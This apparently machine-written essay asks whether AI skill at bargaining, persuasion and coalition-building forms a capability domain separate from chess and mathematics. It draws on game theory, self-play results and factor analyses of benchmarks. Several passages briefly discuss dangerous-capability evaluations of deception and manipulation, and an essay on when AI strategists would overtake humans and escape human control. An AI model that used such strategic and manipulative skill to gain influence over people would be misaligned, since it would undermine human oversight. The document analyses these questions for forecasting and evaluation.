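# Social and strategic reasoning in AI benchmarks, compared with board games and mathematics

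## The skills being compared and what a separate domain would mean

Strategic social reasoning means working out what other people or agents want, believe and will do, then choosing actions to reach a goal that depends on them. A union official does this when deciding how long to hold out in pay talks, and a party leader does it when looking for coalition partners. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long measured progress on other tasks, mainly board games and mathematics problems. Machines beat every human at chess and Go, and in 2026 they began to settle open research problems in mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether the ability behind those results will carry over to bargaining, persuasion and politics, or whether these social skills are a separate capability domain.

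A capability domain is a group of tasks on which performance rises and falls together, and improves together under training, more than it does with performance on tasks outside the group. Addition probably shares a domain with multiplication but not with whistling.

### One task from each family

Suppose that in a chess game White has a king on g6 and a rook on a1, Black has only a king on g8, and it is White's turn. Moving the rook to a8 is checkmate. The board shows everything White needs to find the move, and it wins no matter who is playing Black. Chess is also a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

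A simple example from the second family is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. A mathematician can write this argument in the language of Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic), and Lean then accepts or rejects it. Proofs of hard theorems are far longer, but Lean checks them the same way. Chess games and machine-checked proofs are both formal tasks, meaning that they have fixed rules and a mechanical check of success.

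In an example from the third family, Ana, Ben and Chloe can share 100 coins if any two of them agree on a split, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Ana and Ben settle on 50 each, which leaves Chloe with nothing. Chloe then offers Ben 60 and keeps 40, and Ana responds by offering Chloe 50. Each new offer is better for both people in the proposed deal, and the bidding can go on forever. Whether Ben should take the 60 depends on how he expects the others to behave, which the rules don't specify. If he expects Ana to win Chloe back, he may do better to stay with Ana at 50. If he knows that Ana and Chloe can't stand each other, he can ask for more than 60. Game theorists call this a general-sum game because the players' interests partly coincide, since all three want a deal, and partly conflict, since each wants a different one.

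### Where machines stand in board games and mathematics

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A lead of *d* points predicts an average score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, with a draw counting as half. The best human rating in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), was Magnus Carlsen's 2804, his lowest since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. Chess engines, programs that only play chess, surpassed that level long ago. The developers of Stockfish, the leading engine, wrote that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. In their own tests, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more points. Other researchers use the engine as the standard of correct play. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, for example, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) counted a move as a mistake when it fell far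 enough short of Stockfish's choice.

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are much weaker at chess. Bhaskar and colleagues had several of them play 32 games each against engines of graded strength, then estimated their ratings on the scale used by Lichess, an online chess site. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, while the median grandmaster has 2730 on that scale. (Lichess ratings aren't equivalent to those on the official list, where Carlsen has 2804.) By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 5 points in 100 games against such a grandmaster. The models are improving. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, rated the strongest language model in their study, o3 at its low reasoning setting, at about 758, though on yet another scale.

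Bhaskar and colleagues also built a small language model that incorporates an existing chess network and is rated 2697, close to the median grandmaster. Early in training, the model was rated 1782, but its rating fell to 514 when the researchers replaced the chess network with a written description of the board. A rival model that had lost all 32 of its games had the same rating. In this design, at least, playing strength depended on the chess network. The claim that "AI is superhuman at chess" is therefore true of engines that cannot negotiate at all, but false of the general models that might be able to.

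Mathematics is the better comparison because the general language models do the work themselves. FrontierMath is a problem set from the research institute Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 contains research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. That month, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but could learn little from its 166 dense pages.

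A much larger release followed in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), describes 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had asked to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Three manuscripts have since been withdrawn, leaving 719, and none of the three had a Lean proof. This is a small example of what mechanical checking adds. Lean catches faulty steps even in a long proof, but a Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement if someone translated the problem badly.

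Announcements of this kind are also poor evidence of how often the systems succeed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes, keep quiet about failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Bloom therefore picked 68 open problems, for interest and difficulty, from 652 on a public list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Five AI systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human guidance and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four scored zero. This doesn't contradict the October release, in which a different model worked through a different and much longer list. It means that AI systems in late 2026 can do research mathematics, but not yet on demand.

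### What the social family contains

"Social skill" covers several abilities that may not belong together. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists some of them separately among the capabilities that developers should test for before they release a model. It defines one, political strategy, as the "social modelling and planning necessary for an actor to gain and exercise political influence", and says this must include situations with several actors and a rich social context, not only dealings between two people. The list has separate entries for deception, for persuasion and manipulation, and for long-horizon planning.

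The 2025 forum essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* covers similar ground, but its aim is to identify the point at which humanity would lose control to AI agents. It proposes that this would happen once agents are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world, as practised by chief executives, military officers and statesmen. The essay argues that this ability, like intelligence, is a broad collection of skills rather than a single capability, and that which skills matter depends on the situation.

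The table sets the two lists side by side, with the negotiation over 100 coins as the example.

| Skill | In the negotiation | Shevlane and colleagues | *Not all capabilities will be created equal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling others | Guessing whether Ana will come back with a better offer | Part of political strategy | Predicting individuals and groups |
| Bargaining | Deciding how many coins to ask for | No entry | No entry |
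| Persuasion | Convincing Ben that 40 is fair | Own entry, with manipulation | Among the social skills |
| Deception | Claiming an offer that nobody made | Own entry | Only as manipulation |
| Coalition-building | Getting a partner to sign and to stay | Implied in political strategy | Among the social skills, next to delegation |
| Long-range planning | Keeping a good name for next year's split | Own entry | Plans over years, with the gathering of resources |

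Neither list names bargaining, although it is probably the easiest of the six to measure, because one can count the coins. Planning also differs from the others, because chess players and mathematicians need it too. If a model that is good at proofs is also good at long plans, that is little evidence that it can persuade Ben to do anything. We can't simply treat evidence about one row of the table as evidence about the others.

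TakeOverBench's *Political strategy*, a web page that tracks AI progress on dangerous capabilities, uses the definition of political strategy from Shevlane and colleagues. For lack of a better measure, it relies on the accuracy of forecasts about world events, which Shevlane and colleagues had suggested as an example. But a person can predict elections very well without influencing them.

A commenter on the essay also points out that the human threshold will keep moving, because people will use AI tools too and the best groups will become better strategists. The writer accepts this. Chess tournaments avoid the same problem by banning engines, but politics has no such rule.

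### Three tests of separateness

The **structural test** compares the mathematical form of the problems, without considering the players. In the rook ending above, White has a move that wins against any defence, while the best offer in the split of 100 coins depends on what the others do. Game theory can make this difference exact, but it doesn't settle how a player handles the two problems, since one brain or network might handle both in the same way.

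In the **statistical test**, many people or AI models do the same set of tasks, and researchers check which scores correlate. If the social skills form a separate domain, skill at negotiation should predict skill at persuasion better than it predicts skill at mathematics. A positive correlation between mathematics and negotiation isn't enough to refute this, because a general factor (a single underlying quantity that raises scores on all the tasks) would produce one anyway. Researchers therefore need to check whether scores on the social tasks still correlate with each other after controlling for the general factor.

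In the **causal test**, researchers train one of two copies of a model on mathematics, then have both negotiate. If the trained copy does better, the result shows transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. This test is the most directly relevant to prediction. However, a negative result applies only to the training the researchers tried, and transfer can occur in one direction but not the other.

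The statistical and causal tests can give different results. Suppose a company makes each new model larger and also adds more mathematics problems and negotiation transcripts to its training data. Scores on both skills will rise with every release, so they will be almost perfectly correlated. But the company might be able to drop all the mathematics without making the models worse at negotiating. Mathematics and negotiation would then be one domain under the statistical test but two under the causal test.

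In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models play one another at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, an eight-player game in which players with secret roles argue about whom to vote out. Chess is structurally closer to poker than to Werewolf, since chess and poker both have two players and no conversation, and one side wins what the other loses. The models' results did not follow that similarity. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess and was in the top tier at Werewolf, but lost money at poker. GPT-5.2 clearly won at poker but came fourth in chess. For the nine models with published figures in both chess and poker, the rank correlation works out at only about 0.1 (1 means the same order in both games and 0 means no relation). With so few models, a true correlation of 0.6 could easily produce such a figure by chance. The two best chess players also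 both came from Google, so the pattern may reflect one company's training methods more than the games themselves.

None of the tests measures difficulty, and a separate domain need not be a harder one. Language models produce research mathematics but play chess below the level of a typical grandmaster. Developers have trained these models heavily on mathematics and not much on chess, which is a likelier explanation than chess being harder, especially as engines mastered chess decades earlier. The gap also means that board games and mathematics may not form a single domain. Similarly, persuasion could be quite separate from mathematics and still be easy for a machine.

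The opposed predictions about where AI will gain influence first depend a good deal on whether progress in mathematics predicts progress in influence over people. AI has improved very fast at mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of primary-school problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mint attributes the speed to the subject's precise rules and to its plainly right or wrong answers, which let a model learn from its mistakes. Persuading a parliament has neither feature. If the skills share a domain all the same, mathematics scores can serve as an early warning of growing influence. If they don't, influence over people could lag years behind, or it could grow unnoticed by those watching the mathematics scores.

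The 2025 essay describes a version of the first possibility, in which an AI system that improves itself very quickly would have to learn about people almost entirely from records, with hardly any live interaction, and might therefore never become a superhuman strategist. The writer calls this outcome implausible but doesn't say why.

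## How bargaining differs from chess and proof in game theory

In chess, Go and two-player poker, a player can work out from the rules alone a strategy that is safe against every possible opponent. Bargaining has no such strategy, which is the main difference the structural test shows. This difference also helps explain why machines mastered board games so early.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose Ana picks a row of the table below while Ben, without seeing her choice, picks a column. Ben then pays Ana the number of coins in the cell, or collects from her if the number is negative.

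| | Ben picks column 1 | Ben picks column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ana picks row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If Ana always picks the same row, Ben can find out and choose the column that costs her a coin. She does better by choosing at random. If she picks row 1 with probability $p$, her average gain is $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ against column 1 and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ against column 2. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, at $p=0.4$, where both are 0.2. Ana then gains 0.2 coins a round on average whatever Ben does, even if he knows her probabilities. Ben can likewise limit his average loss to 0.2 coins by picking column 1 with probability 0.4.

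Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, derives a general formula for tables of this size. If neither player has a single safest choice, a table with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row has the value $(AD-BC)/(A-B-C+D)$. Here that gives 1/5, or 0.2 again.

It is no accident that Ana's guarantee equals Ben's limit. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two numbers agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If $M$ is the table of payoffs, and $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities that the two players assign to their choices, then

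$$\max_x \min_y x^{T}My = \min_y \max_x x^{T}My = v.$$

The left side is the most that Ana can guarantee herself, and the middle is the lowest average gain Ben can hold her to. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) gives a short proof that the two are equal. It uses John Nash's later theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Take any equilibrium and call Ana's average gain there $v$. Ben can't gain by switching, so Ana's strategy guarantees her at least $v$. Ana can't gain by switching either, so Ben's strategy holds her to at most $v$. Since Ana can never guarantee herself more than Ben can hold her to, both numbers equal $v$.

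A player with an equilibrium strategy therefore needs no information about the opponent. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that this player can't lose on average if the game is fair or the players alternate sides. The two players don't need to find the same equilibrium either. According to *Student of Games* (2021), combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another always produces an equilibrium.

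An equilibrium strategy provides this safety but isn't designed to exploit weak opponents. In the game above, Ben loses 0.2 coins a round to Ana's mixture however badly he picks. In chess and poker, though, mistakes usually hurt the player who makes them, so a player who sticks to an equilibrium will beat opponents who make mistakes. Because chess has no hidden information, its equilibrium play needs no randomness.

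### Self-play without human data

Since a safe strategy depends only on the rules, a program can look for one by training against copies of itself, a method called self-play. The best-known example is AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess and a neural network with random initial settings.

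AlphaZero's network estimates the result of the game from any position and assigns a probability to each legal move. A search uses both to look ahead and produces a new set of move probabilities, which AlphaZero uses to choose moves for both sides. When the game ends, AlphaZero scores the final position by the rules, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those from the search.

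AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It had discovered the twelve most common human openings by itself.

Self-play doesn't always settle down like this. Suppose Ana and Ben each keep choosing the best reply to the other's last choice. Row 1 leads to column 2, which leads to row 2, then column 1, then row 1 again, and the cycle never ends. At every step, an opponent who predicted the choice could win at least a coin. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) includes such a cycle in a game with no hidden information. The claim in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games without hidden information therefore holds only for suitable training methods.

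One remedy is to learn from the whole history of play. Many methods track regret, which is how much better a player would have done by always taking some other action. If both players keep their average regret close to zero, the averages of their strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium, though their strategies at any given moment may not. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* that several standard methods cycle or diverge unless the strategies are averaged, while newer methods, including their own, converge without averaging. Their proofs are for two-player zero-sum games.

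A program can also become superhuman without reaching an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm mention two systems that beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. People later learned to beat both, possibly because neither system's training method was guaranteed to converge.

### Dividing ten coins

Suppose two players have to divide 10 coins. Each asks for a whole number of coins without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing. Economists call this a demand game.

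Every exact split of the 10 is an equilibrium. If the players ask for 6 and 4, a player who asks for more gets nothing, and a player who asks for less gets less. The same is true of 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. Both players asking for all 10 is also an equilibrium, even though they get nothing, because neither can do better by changing only their own demand.

An agent might learn through self-play to ask for 6 of 10 coins in the first role and 4 in the second. (The roles must differ somehow, if only in who comes first on the screen.) It always reaches agreement with its copies and averages 5 coins a game. It then meets people who always ask for 5. In the first role, the demands add up to 11 and the agent gets nothing. In the second, the agent gets 4, the other player gets 5, and one coin remains unclaimed. The agent's average falls from 5 coins to 2, although it follows one equilibrium perfectly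 and the people follow another.

More self-play would not reveal the problem, because every game against a copy ends with a full split. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone can't guarantee good results with humans, even with infinite computing power and memory. They were writing about Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) had found that a self-play agent did very well at the game among its copies but scored below average among copies of a strong agent built on human games.

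The argument applies to training without human data. A language model is trained on many texts in which people split things in half, and would probably ask for 5 from the start. But it won't learn from those texts what a particular union will settle for this year.

### Choosing among agreements

The rules of the demand game don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. Precedent or a sense of fairness might settle it, and an equal split has the advantage of being obvious. Each player's best demand depends on what the other will ask for, so a bargainer, unlike a chess engine, has to estimate how likely each demand is. Suppose an agent is sure that its opponent will ask for either 4 or 5. Asking for 5 guarantees 5 coins, while asking for 6 yields 6 coins if the opponent asks for 4 and nothing otherwise. The agent should therefore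 ask for 6 only if it thinks the probability that its opponent will ask for 4 is above 5/6.

In 1950 Nash proposed a way to single out one agreement. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the values of an agreement to the two players, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be what they get if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains,

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2),$$

among all the possible agreements that leave neither player worse off than no deal. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. No other agreement may be better for one player without being worse for the other, and players in identical positions must do equally well. Changing the scale on which a player measures value must make no difference, and neither must removing options that the rule wouldn't have chosen anyway.

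With 10 coins and nothing for either side if talks fail, the product of the two players' gains is $x(10-x)$, where $x$ is the first player's share. It is 25 at an equal split and 24 at 6 and 4, so the solution is 5 each. If the first player can get 2 coins elsewhere, the product becomes $(x-2)(10-x)$, which is 15 at an equal split and 16 at 6 and 4, so the solution is now 6 and 4. The demand that left the agent with nothing would be reasonable for someone with a good alternative.

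Real bargainers rarely know all these numbers. A union has a fair idea of how long its strike fund will last, but the employer doesn't, and both have reason to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Following the Nash solution also doesn't protect a player, because one who asks for 5 on the basis of the formula still gets nothing if the opponent insists on 6.

Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect payoffs, binds nobody and can't be checked. It is useless in a two-player zero-sum game, because any message that helps the sender must hurt a listener who acts on it, so the listener should ignore it. In the demand game it can help. If the first player says "I'll ask for 5" and the second believes it, the second should ask for 5 too, and the first then has no reason to go back on the statement. But the same reasoning applies to "I'll ask for 7". Each player wants the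 other to believe a different number, and there is always an equilibrium in which the players ignore what is said. Claims about hidden facts are even harder to believe, because someone can gain as much from a false claim as from a true one. For example, a worker without a rival job offer gains as much from claiming to have one as a worker who has one.

Words also need a shared meaning before they can influence anyone. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) say that an agent trained from scratch by self-play in a cooperative game with free conversation would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

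### Proof and the value of a good checker

In game-theoretic terms, looking for a proof is a one-player search. The number of possible steps is enormous, but whether a finished proof is valid doesn't depend on what anybody wants or believes, and the proof assistant Lean can check it.

Developers can use such a checker for training as well as testing. They have a model attempt a problem many times, check each attempt automatically, and adjust the model to make the successful attempts more likely. This training signal is called a verifiable reward. AlphaZero was rewarded according to the results of its finished games, as determined by the rules, and a model can likewise be rewarded for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. Computers can generate and check millions of attempts without human judgment, which probably explains much of the fast progress in mathematics.

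Hard problems remain hard even with a checker, which gives no credit for an almost correct proof. A model that never solves a problem therefore gets no useful signal from attempting it. Checking only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

Feedback in social tasks is usually slower and noisier than in chess or proof. Pay talks can last for months, and it may take years to find out whether the settlement was good. Suppose one version of a negotiating agent closes 50% of its deals and a new version closes 52%. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a developer would need almost 10,000 negotiations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A program can play that many chess games against itself overnight, but each of these negotiations needs a person on the other side.

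People also change their behaviour in response to the agent. If it bluffs all the time, its counterparts will stop believing it, and last year's data will no longer describe them. Developers can use simulated counterparts instead, but the agent may then learn a convention that works only with them, as with the 6 and 4 split. Developers could also ask people to rate the agent's performance, which is faster than waiting for results but rewards whatever impresses the raters.

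Some social tasks give quick, countable results. A charity appeal either raises money within minutes or doesn't, so it's much easier to train on than the survival of a coalition government. By this argument, AI should improve faster at this kind of persuasion than at coalition-building, even though both depend on people.

### Seven tasks compared

The table places seven tasks by the features discussed so far.

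| Task | Conflict of interest | Communication | Checkability | Dependence on real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Total, between two players | None needed | Exact, by the rules | None |
| Two-player poker | Total, between two players | Through bets | Exact, though luck obscures skill | None for safe play |
| Six-player poker | Total across the table, but not within every pair | Through bets, with no collusion allowed | Exact, though luck obscures skill | Possible in theory, small in practice |
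| Formal proof | None | None needed | Exact, if the formal statement is right | None for validity |
| Diplomacy | Total across the board, with temporary alliances | Free talk, or moves alone in the "no-press" version | Exact at the end of the game | High |
| Wage bargaining | Partial | Free talk, much of it cheap | Pay is countable, but the full value of a deal emerges slowly | High |
| Legislative coalitions | Partial and shifting | Free talk, in public and in private | Votes are countable, but success is slow and disputed | High |

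In the game Diplomacy, the rules determine exactly who won, but a win against one group of players may be weak evidence of how an agent will do against another group, whose members may have different habits about whom to support and when. A developer can therefore have a verifiable reward and still train an agent for the wrong opponents.

The zero-sum label also means much less with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm note that adding a dummy player who makes no decisions can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. In the demand game, the dummy could be a banker who supplies the coins. The three players' gains and losses would then cancel out, but the two original players would still have to agree on a split.

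### Six-player poker as the hard case

Six-player poker is hard to place in either group of tasks. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to explain the theoretical problem. In this game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, but they can be evenly spaced in infinitely many ways. If each player works out a different equilibrium, their positions probably won't be evenly spaced. Six-player poker could have the same problem, and no theorem guarantees that self-play will find a safe strategy for it.

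Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. It learned without data from human games, starting with random play against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much more one of the players would have gained by acting differently at each decision, then made the actions that would have gained the most more likely in future hands. During real games, it also searched ahead for a better strategy, taking into account that its opponents might change theirs.

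In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25. The reported *p*-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.055. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the experiments make luck an unlikely explanation for the wins, but the size of Pluribus's advantage remains uncertain.

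Data is much harder to get from people than from self-play. Brown and Sandholm estimated that the computing for the self-play stage would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. The professionals in the main experiment shared $50,000, and their 10,000 hands still left a wide margin of error.

Self-play can work well without a guarantee. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) offers an explanation for its success in poker. Some multiplayer games break down into separate two-player contests, so that each player's total is the sum of the results against each opponent. If each contest is zero-sum, the game starts to resemble a two-player zero-sum game.

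Playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't by itself make a player safe. In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can either defend or relax. It is an equilibrium for players 1 and 2 to attack each other while player 0 relaxes. But if they both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses to both. Equilibrium only requires that no player would gain by switching alone, so it doesn't rule out players 1 and 2 switching together as a coalition.

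MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, that an equilibrium of the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in each two-player contest. Suppose that $\delta$ measures how far the payoffs of an $n$-player game are from a sum of such contests, and $\gamma$ measures the most that a player could gain by switching within one contest. Under their conditions, a strategy learned by self-play does worse against new opponents than it did in training by at most

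$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

They tested the idea on a three-player version of Leduc poker, which has only eight cards. Among the strategies that self-play found, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004. The formula's limit was about 2.5 times the worst loss they measured against other self-play strategies. Both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players use shared conventions to give each other hints. Full Texas hold'em is too large for the same check, so the explanation of Pluribus's success is still a conjecture.

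If the conjecture is right, the number of players matters less than whether they need one another. A poker player can win without making an agreement with anyone at the table, and the rules forbid secret agreements. The poker program Pluribus didn't adapt to its opponents' habits, so its success is weak evidence that a machine can read particular people. A party leader without a majority, however, has to find partners, who may be negotiating with someone else.

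## Whether the skills vary together in people and in AI models

Poker and coalition talks are different problems, but the same players might still be good at both. Researchers can test this statistically by checking which scores rise and fall together. Scores on academic and technical tasks are strongly correlated in people, and even more strongly in AI models. However, almost none of the tasks behind the AI results involve another party, so those results can't show whether scores on bargaining or persuasion would vary with the rest.

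### How factor analysis works

Suppose 500 people take several tests, and a researcher rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest model of the results is

$$x_i=\lambda_i g+e_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, and $g$ is the general factor. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between the test and the factor. The remainder $e_i$ covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only this test needs. If the remainders are unrelated to one another and to $g$, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, and the factor explains a share $\lambda_i^2$ of the variance (a measure of how widely scores are spread) on test $i$.

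Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. The researcher then compares those correlations with the ones the loadings predict. If a few tests correlate with each other much more than predicted, they probably share a second factor.

A test battery might contain two mathematics tests with loadings of 0.9 and two negotiation tests with loadings of 0.65.

| Pair of tests | Correlation predicted by the general factor | Observed correlation | Difference |
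|---|---|---|---|
| Both mathematics | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| One of each | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Both negotiation | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

A factor that affects only negotiation could account for the missing 0.38. It would have a loading of about 0.61 on each negotiation test and explain 38% of the variance, nearly as much as the general factor's 42%. Negotiation would then be a separate domain, even though it correlates fairly well with mathematics.

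Without one of the negotiation tests, the last row of the table disappears, and the general factor fits all the remaining correlations perfectly. It still leaves 58% of the variance on the other negotiation test unexplained. In this example, 38 of those percentage points are negotiation skill and 20 are noise, but there is no way to separate the two from the data, even with a hundred more mathematics tests.

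Even when the battery includes both negotiation tests, a common summary can hide the social factor. Principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. In the example, this first component captures 74%. The second captures less variance than a single test does, and a standard rule discards components that small. A researcher could therefore correctly report that the rule supports only one component and that it explains most of the variance, even though negotiation has a large factor of its own.

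### General ability in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence since then. The correlations are overwhelmingly positive across tests, populations and cultures, and a single component typically explains 40–60% of the variance. When psychologists build separate test batteries to measure different abilities, the general factors from each correlate at more than 0.95. The general factor also predicts education and job performance.

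John Carroll surveyed a large number of factor analyses and arranged human abilities in a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Tests of one broad ability correlate with tests of the others, but more strongly with each other. A capability domain would show the same pattern, so a strong general factor in people is compatible with a separate social domain.

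The general factor might not cover social skill very well. Krakauer cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg's objection that it relies too much on analytical reasoning and neglects practical reasoning. Howard Gardner, another critic, counted understanding other people as a separate intelligence. Arthur Jensen, who defended the general factor, called it a "distillate" of performance on a limited set of tasks. If those tasks don't include bargaining, the factor can't show whether skill at bargaining varies with the other skills. The factor's link with performance at work hints that it covers some social skill, since most jobs involve other people, but most jobs also require reading, planning and arithmetic, which could explain the link.

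Psychologists disagree about whether the general factor is a real ability or only a summary of the correlations. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that every test draws on many small mental processes and that different tests share some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 independent processes of equal importance and each test uses a random half of them. Two tests will then share about 250 of their 500 processes and correlate at about 0.5, even though no general ability exists. Skill in mathematics and skill in negotiation might correlate in people for this reason, since both need memory, attention and patience with detail.

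Negotiation is also harder to measure than algebra. What someone earns in a single negotiation depends a good deal on the partner, so one result is an unreliable measure of skill. Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that reflects lasting differences between people. The observed correlation between two tests equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the mathematics test has a reliability of 0.9 and the single negotiation only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.31. Averaging each person's results over ten negotiations with different partners would raise the reliability to about 0.81 and the observed correlation to about 0.51. For both people and AI models, a low correlation between a cognitive test and one round of bargaining is therefore weak evidence that the two skills are separate.

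### From three factors to one in AI models

Studies of AI test models instead of people, and use benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) instead of mental tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 GPT-3-era models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51.

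Burnell and colleagues also found signs that abilities do not always vary together. Instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. But 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.9.

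Later studies mostly found one factor. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They concluded that the scores show achievement rather than intelligence, roughly as a school exam does. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ran from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

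The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, found that these scores match the models' actual results well. Its article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second had "borderline" statistical significance, and the others were no larger than noise.

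That second component had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software by itself, and negative weights on visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness". Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and that this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

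Two kinds of world could produce such a dominant first component. In the one Epoch calls "deep", a single underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves the whole model. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers do all of it at once because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent one. In a contingent world, models would get better at negotiating only if somebody invested in it, however fast they improved at mathematics.

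A separate analysis by Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's description of its method reverses the last two numbers, but the order used here fits its conclusion that correlations are "nearly as high" across categories as within them. The description also gives the number of benchmarks as 15, while the introduction gives 17.

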